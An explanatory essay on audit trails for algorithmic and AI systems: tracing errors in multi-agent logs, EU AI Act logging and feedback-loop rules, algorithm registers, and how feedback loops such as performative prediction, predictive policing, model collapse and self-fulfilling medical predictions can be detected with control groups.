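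Solozobov also compared how many of the six parts of his record different systems produce without extra equipment. Systems built on fixed rules produce five, mixtures of rules and machine learning produce three, machine learning with human review produces one, and groups of AI agents that delegate work to each other produce none. He assigned these scores by reasoning about each type of system, not by measuring real ones. Two of the agents' zeros, for context and time, mean only that someone would have to add logging. The more serious gap is that an ordinary log records what an agent did, but not who authorised it or why the agent chose that action.

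### The stock market's audit trail

Regulators needed almost five months to publish their account of the 2010 flash crash. Exchanges and brokers kept separate records, so tracing one order through all of them was slow. In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges and the brokers' regulator to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database for American shares and stock options. Firms report each step in an order's life, including its arrival, any changes, and its cancellation or execution, with identifiers that link the steps.

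Links like these would have made Knight Capital's error obvious, because its router made nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. Firms report only after the trading day, though, so the database helps investigators but can't stop a cascade in progress. It also leaves out futures, which a different regulator oversees. To trace the 2010 selling back to the sale of E-mini futures that set it off, investigators would still have to match two sets of records.

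Critics of the project object that a central record of investors' trading is an attractive target for thieves and gives the government too much information about people who aren't suspected of anything. Exchanges and brokers have also fought over who should pay for it.

Both disputes are harder to avoid when one database holds everything. Singh and colleagues think that storage needs and the sensitivity of the data favour leaving records with the organisations that made them, and they see promise in searches across many separate databases. In the milk example, a regulator could send 7F3A to the warehouse, the shop and the dairy, and each would return one or two entries. A thief who broke into one database would get only that company's records. But if one company has lost its records or refuses to answer, the chain breaks.

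### Finding the culprit in an agent's log

A trail is useful only if someone can find the error in it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the error in logs from groups of AI agents. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 agent systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each log. This took them 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

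The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Z is 1 for a failed run τ and 0 for a successful one, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, then its position is

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

This works well when one mistake makes a task fail, but less well for a feedback loop. Changing either bookseller's rule would have stopped the price of *The Making of a Fly* from rising, but the formula would attribute the rise to whichever seller repriced first.

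Models that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but they found the exact step where the error occurred in only about 9%, which was worse than guessing. Models that went through the log step by step found the exact step in 14.2% of cases. No single method achieved both 53.5% and 14.2%, though the two figures are often quoted together. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for those of 93 to 130 steps. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

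The methods did better at finding patterns across many failures. In the logs of one agent system, all three identified the agent that the experts had blamed most often. A developer can therefore use the combined results to learn which agent to improve, even though the methods are too unreliable to explain any single failure.

The best results since then come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its method first works out which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then marks the steps that may have gone wrong, traces where each problem came from and where it spread, and asks a language model which correction would have made the task succeed. In one log, an agent retrieves a ranking of films at step 12, a second agent uses it at step 16 to compare two lists, and step 19 gives the number of shared films as five instead of six. The missing film was in the ranking from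 step 12, so the error is at step 16, where the second agent overlooked it.

| Method, tested on Who&When | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 62–63% | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 69–72% | 49–53% | 69–72% |

The ranges cover three recent models, and the figures are Deng and colleagues' own. Better models alone have evidently not solved the problem, since the simple method still rarely finds the exact step. But it gets close to the right step about as often as the elaborate method does, which may be enough if a person will read the passage anyway. An automatic repair that relied on the exact step would still be applied at the wrong step about half the time.

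Deng and colleagues report that they identified the exact step in 80.3% of 300 logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The benchmark's makers planted an error in each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, 12,326 according to *ReCast* (2026). Planting the errors makes the cause of each failure certain, but the errors can be conspicuous. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program that examines the words of each step separately. It found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs in the two agent systems whose logs include the agents' reasoning. In one of these systems, the reasoning stopped at the error in 310 of 311 runs, so a person could find the error by checking where the reasoning stopped, without reading the text.

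Models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added further reasoning after the error. Untrained models' scores fell by at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues used untrained models, so their 80.3% probably doesn't depend on this clue. The 53% on Who&When is still a better guide to practice, because those agents made their mistakes on their own.

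### Recording what each system received

Deng and colleagues' method has to guess which steps depended on which, because the logs don't record this. Records like the four in the milk example would supply it. Logs often leave out inputs as well. Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not everything it read. TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also includes the context each agent had at every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Investigators need the inputs because an agent that misreads a correct table can produce the same output as one that correctly reads a wrong table. In the film example, they could blame step 16 only because the log contained the ranking.

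In a commercial AI product, the input that reaches the model may be very different from what the user typed. Neumann and Singh explain that software may add the user's saved preferences, and that the developer's instructions and the platform's rules can then change the result. Each of these changes may come from a different company. To find out which change caused a harmful answer, an auditor needs the text at each stage.

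Neumann and Singh argue that current audits miss this because they usually examine either the model alone or the finished product. In their mental-health example, an audit of the model would not cover the crisis-detection service, and an audit of the product might reveal the unnecessary formal report but not its cause. They want audits to follow data from one component to the next, and to test components in combination as well as separately. This is a research proposal that they have not tried. Such audits will be especially hard with AI agents, which may choose different tools each time they run, so an audit of one run may not apply to the next. Because publishing a product's safety instructions could help people get around them, Neumann and Singh suggest disclosing such details selectively.

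Some causes lie outside the running software. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) recommends that organisations keep records from the time they commission a system until after its decisions have taken effect. At Knight Capital, for instance, a log of the trading could show the runaway orders, but not the earlier decisions that left untested code on the servers.

Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording or releasing too much. A company can hide an embarrassing fact by releasing it among a million pages, and can do so by accident if nobody has considered what the reader needs. For a cascade, the links between records should take priority, because an investigator who has them can request the details of the few steps that matter.

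### What European law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, the duties begin on August 2, 2028.

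The articles don't require a common identifier, so two companies can both obey the law and still have logs that nobody can connect. Six months of logs may also be too little to trace a slow cascade, such as the decline of AI models trained on other models' output. The Act's logging duties would probably not apply to any of the four programs in the milk example, since buying and pricing milk is not a high-risk use.

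### A register of algorithms

An audit trail is hard to follow if nobody knows which systems are involved. Chiodo and Müller propose a public register that would describe each important algorithmic system, who controls it, where it operates and how it behaves. They would combine this with licences for people or companies that develop or deploy algorithms, and regulators could revoke a licence after serious harm. Unlike a log, a register could help before anything goes wrong, because a company could look up which other algorithms its own are likely to interact with.

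Chiodo and Müller calculate that even a register of government systems alone might do a lot. If it reduced the number of unseen systems by 10%, the number of interactions among unseen systems would fall by 19%, because

1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

This counts an interaction as dealt with even when only one of its two systems is on the register. That is reasonable for a circuit breaker, since one seller's breaker would have stopped both booksellers. But recognising a loop in advance requires knowing both halves, and if 10% of systems are registered, both halves are known for only 1% of pairs (0.1²). If 70% are registered, the share is 49%, compared with 91% if one registered system is enough. A register of systems that often meet, such as self-driving cars in one country, would therefore reveal more than a register of the same size spread across many kinds of system.

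The obvious objection to a register is the expense. Chiodo and Müller agree that registering every algorithm is impossible, and would include only systems above some threshold of scale, impact and risk. Large companies would do most of the paperwork, while small ones could consult the register without joining it. But small systems can also cause cascades, and neither bookseller's system would have come near any sensible threshold.

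Companies will also object that a register would expose their trade secrets. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because the software belonged to another company and was protected as intellectual property. Chiodo and Müller reply that an entry can describe behaviour without revealing the method. For instance, it would help other drivers just to know which cars are self-driving. In the booksellers' case, the entry "sets its price each day as a fixed multiple of the cheapest rival's" would have been enough to warn of a loop without revealing the multiple. A trading firm could reasonably refuse to publish even that much about its strategy, but it could tell a regulator in confidence.

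A register raises fewer privacy problems than an audit trail because its entries describe systems, not their users. Keeping the entries accurate may be harder, because developers update software constantly and an AI agent that chooses its tools as it works may behave differently from its description a day after the entry is filed. If the agent's logs included its identifier from the register, an investigator would at least know whom to ask.

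## How can an audit reveal feedback loops that run through the outside world?

An identifier such as 7F3A can trace a request from one program to the next, but it can't trace a decision's effects through the outside world and back into the data. Suppose a bank's software rates a loan applicant as a poor risk, so the bank charges her a high interest rate. The payments strain her budget, and she defaults. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar case to show how a prediction can help cause what it predicts. The default then enters next year's training data as an ordinary fact about people like her. Every log is correct, but none shows that the interest rate contributed to the default.

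A circuit breaker wouldn't help either, because the loop repeats only when the bank retrains its model, perhaps once a year, and each year's data looks much like the last.

Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, describe a loop of this kind in Chicago. A computer-generated police list gave priority to people who had more contact with the police. Officers paid more attention to people on the list, which produced more contacts for the software to count. One man with no criminal record got onto the list after a drive-by shooting injured him. Matias and Wright argue that a test for bias could not have protected him, because such tests suit a system that judges cases independently, whereas this one reflected what the police were already doing. They also think nobody can yet reliably predict what such loops will do.

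### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Suppose a web shop forecasts the weekly sales of a kettle, and displays products more prominently when it expects them to sell well. Without a forecast, the kettle would sell m = 10 a week, and each unit of the forecast x adds e sales, so average sales are m + e × x. Once a month the shop retrains its model on the latest sales. The best-fitting model predicts their average, so the next forecast is

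xₜ₊₁ = m + e × xₜ.

The number e is the loop gain. If e is 0.5, the forecasts run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, and settle at m/(1 − e) = 20. If e is 1.1, they run 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4, and reach about 640 after 20 retrainings. The equation puts no limit on this growth, though the shop would eventually run out of customers.

Someone will eventually notice the growing forecast. The settled one is harder to catch because the shop forecasts 20 sales and makes 20. The model is perfect by any measure of accuracy, even though half of the sales happen only because of the forecast.

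Perdomo and colleagues generalise this case. They write D(θ) for the data that results when people act on a model with settings θ. The data has sensitivity ε if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one dataset into the other. Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here γ measures how sharply the model's loss (its penalty for errors) curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. For the shop, with squared errors as the loss, β equals γ and the condition is that e is below 1.

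The theorem makes several demanding assumptions. The loss must have a single bowl-shaped minimum, which is not generally true of large neural networks. Each retraining must find that minimum exactly and use unlimited data. With limited data, the guarantee requires the sensitivity ε to be below half the limit, and retraining then only gets close to the stable model. The same model must also produce the same data each time it is deployed, so the theory doesn't cover people who change their habits gradually. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if either condition on the loss is missing or ε reaches the limit, but a particular system may still converge.

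A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest average loss. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't include the case where no model is used, so it can't define the effect of deploying one. In the kettle example, the theory describes how the forecast reaches 20 but can't represent the 10 sales the shop would have made without a forecast.

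### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

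If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run share of red balls is random rather than one half, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split between the districts is equally likely. If officers would discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, eventually every patrol goes to B.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the model on estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day, so patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days each, the model moved towards allocating all patrols to the first district. Crimes that residents report themselves reduce the error, because they reach the police wherever the patrols are. If reported and discovered crimes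 count equally, the researchers' formula puts the first district's share at about 60%, which is much closer to 56.7% but assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate.

The correction gives a discovered crime less weight when a patrol was likely to be there. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and each day for 1,000 days the software sends a patrol to A with a probability of 90% and to B with a probability of 10%. If officers discover a crime on one visit in ten, they record about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the probability of a patrol gives 100 for both districts (90/0.9 and 10/0.1). Ensign and colleagues used a version that randomly discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves about 9 in each. This only filters the input, so the software doesn't need to change. In simulations of the commercial program PredPol, the uncorrected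 forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the true rates, with a lot of noise.

These are simulations, and they assume that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go. If officers search people more often in one district, the records from that district will be too high even after the correction. For the correction to work, each district must also have a nonzero chance of being patrolled. Software that always sends patrols to the district with the higher score never collects data from the other one, and weighting can't replace the missing data.

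### Models trained on models

A similar loop causes model collapse, in which AI models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known.

A simple calculation explains the loss of variety. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. A 1,000-word sample from the model has a 37% chance of not containing the word. If a second model learns only from a sample without the word, neither it nor any later model in the chain will use it. If each model learns only from 1,000 words generated by the one before, the word has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer words and facts. Common words survive, so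 a test of ordinary writing may detect little of the loss. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on finding machine-made text in training data, describes how models trained this way can remain fluent while their facts get worse.

In the calculation, each generation's text replaces the previous one's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) later found that collapse no longer occurs if developers instead keep the original human data and add the machine-made data to it. Even so, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which accumulated synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

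It remains unsettled how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers collapse inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, and reports that it typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh human data. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small, fixed shares of real data don't seem to prevent collapse, but a large enough amount does. An earlier experiment with a small language model found damage from as little as 1% synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) disputes that this holds generally. It found that a single round of large-scale training on synthetic data doesn't necessarily make a model worse, and that the right kind in the right mixture can help considerably, although textbook-style synthetic text did show signs of collapse. However,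 a single round is weak evidence about the feedback loop, which runs over many rounds.

All these results concern known mixtures. A developer who collects text from the web doesn't know how much of it was written by models, and *SynthSentry* notes that the earlier studies of collapse give no method for judging an unlabelled collection. Labelling text when a model produces it would solve this with little effort, provided the label survives copying and people don't remove it.

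### An accurate model that harms patients

Some feedback loops do harm before anyone retrains the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. A model predicts who will survive six months, and the hospital treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients.

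Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the therapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours. The last column shows the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Policy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
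| Only slow tumours get it | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's accuracy score goes up. A calibration check would at first reveal a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 30%, which is exactly right for patients who don't get the therapy, so retraining removes the calibration gap that was the only warning.

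*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar spiral. A model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital reserves its heart-lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance. Such patients die without the machine, and the retrained model gives the next such patient a 0% chance. Both this case and the radiotherapy case are hypothetical.

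Accuracy can also fall because a model is useful. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop, and doctors treat her in time to prevent it. The prediction then counts as a mistake. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate, and a hospital that judged it by accuracy might switch it off.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a result that makes this quite general. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then either treatment hasn't changed or it has changed only where it makes no difference. Their proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. Within that setting, an auditor who knows the earlier policy and whether the predicted outcome is a good one can tell from a rise or fall in the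 AUC whether the model did harm. For radiotherapy, a rise means harm. For a drug that prevents heart attacks and that nobody used to get, a fall means benefit.

A prediction can keep people from learning whether it was right, even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because they predict a patient will die, and he would have died even with treatment, the prediction was right, but they can't confirm that from his death.

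### What the control group reveals

To find the loop, an auditor needs some patients whose treatment doesn't depend on the prediction. Suppose the hospital network in the radiotherapy example sees 2,000 patients with fast-growing tumours a year, and a lottery gives 200 of them the therapy regardless of the model's prediction. After six months, 100 of the 200 are alive (50%), compared with 540 of the other 1,800 (30%). The gap is more than five times its standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so chance is a very poor explanation. If all 1,800 had received the therapy, about 360 more would have been alive at six months, but the model's accuracy figures don't show this.

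The control group has to be large enough. With 20 patients in the lottery and 180 outside it, the same gap would be less than twice its standard error, and a hospital could reasonably attribute it to chance. The selection also has to be random. If doctors chose the 200, they might choose the fittest, who would have lived longer anyway.

The shop can measure its loop in the same way, by displaying a random share of its products without regard to the forecast. If similar kettles sell 10 a week in that group and 20 elsewhere, a forecast of 20 is adding 10 sales, so e is 0.5. Untouched cases also weaken the loop if the shop includes them in its training data. With a share r of untouched cases, the gain falls from e to (1 − r) × e. At e = 1.1, any share above about 9% brings the gain below 1, so the loop no longer runs away. A share of 20% gives a gain of 0.88, and the forecast settles at about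 83, which is still more than eight times the 10 kettles that would sell without the forecast's influence.

Cases in a control group can still be affected by the cases outside it. A customer who buys the prominently displayed kettle doesn't buy the one in the control group, so the control group sells less than it would have if the shop had never used forecasts, and the comparison exaggerates the forecasts' effect. Assigning whole hospitals, cities or regions at random reduces this problem but requires many of them. Other companies' software may also be part of the loop, and Chiodo and Müller point out that those who deploy an algorithm may be unable to see what else is operating around it, even if they try.

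If there was never a control group, an auditor can compare outcomes before and after deployment. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend monitoring patients' outcomes and treatments, not just accuracy. They warn that other policies may have changed at the same time, or that outcomes may already have been improving. They think the best test is a trial that randomly gives some care providers access to the model. A before-and-after comparison is much better than nothing, but it needs records from before deployment, which an organisation can't create afterwards.

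The audit trail should also record how likely each decision was. If the log shows that a patrol went to district A and that the probability of sending it there was 90%, an auditor can apply the correction that Ensign and colleagues used. Decision provenance could carry this probability along with the decision's other inputs. It could also carry the label on machine-made text, so that later developers can recognize such text when it comes back as data.

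### The price of leaving cases alone

With a control group, a system sometimes doesn't do what its operator believes is best. For a bank, the cost is mostly money. If it lends $5,000 each to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject, and 20 of them repay nothing, it loses $100,000 and learns whether its rejections are justified. The 20 borrowers are left with debts they can't manage. In policing, random patrols may leave a district with less protection than it needs, or subject its residents to more searches.

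In medicine, choosing treatment by lottery may lead to a patient's death. A lottery is easiest to defend when nobody knows which option is better, as was the case before the hospital introduced its radiotherapy model. The patients in that lottery would receive the treatment everyone used to get. Continuing the lottery once the results are clear would be wrong, so the hospital should decide in advance when to check the results and how large a difference would end the trial. Balcarcel and colleagues add that randomised trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

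Other sources of evidence have smaller drawbacks. A hospital could introduce a model ward by ward in random order, so that every ward eventually gets it. It could randomise only the borderline cases, where either decision is defensible. In the heart-lung example, it could compare patients just below the 10% threshold with those just above it without randomising anyone, but it would learn nothing about patients far from the threshold.

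*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and separating out cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or provided treatment even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. This uses data that hospitals already have. But doctors who treat despite such a prediction often have a reason, such as a patient who looks stronger than her test results, so these cases may be unusually hopeful.

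Developers can also build models that predict the outcome under each treatment instead of the outcome in general. For example, a radiotherapy model might predict that a patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 50% chance with the therapy and 30% without it, so the hospital could see whom to treat. Balcarcel and colleagues explain that such models ideally learn from randomised trials. If they learn from ordinary records, they depend on the assumption that the data includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

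Developers can look for feedback loops before deployment without withholding anything from anyone. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* describes FairSense, a program that simulates many possible futures of a system and its surroundings and identifies the factors that most affect the result. Developers can then monitor those factors after launch. But someone has to specify how people in the simulation will respond, and usually nobody knows this. If the developers of the radiotherapy model had assumed that the therapy helps both kinds of patient equally, their simulation would have missed most of the harm.

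### A narrow rule in the AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The July 2026 postponement covers this duty too.

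The rule would cover a credit-scoring model that updates itself with every repayment. It doesn't apply to a model that has stopped learning, although such a model can push borrowers into default just as easily. Lawyers could argue either way about a model that a bank replaces once a year with a retrained version. The radiotherapy model would do its harm in the first months of use, without learning anything. The article also doesn't specify how a developer should find a loop, and it doesn't require a control group or a record of each decision's probability.
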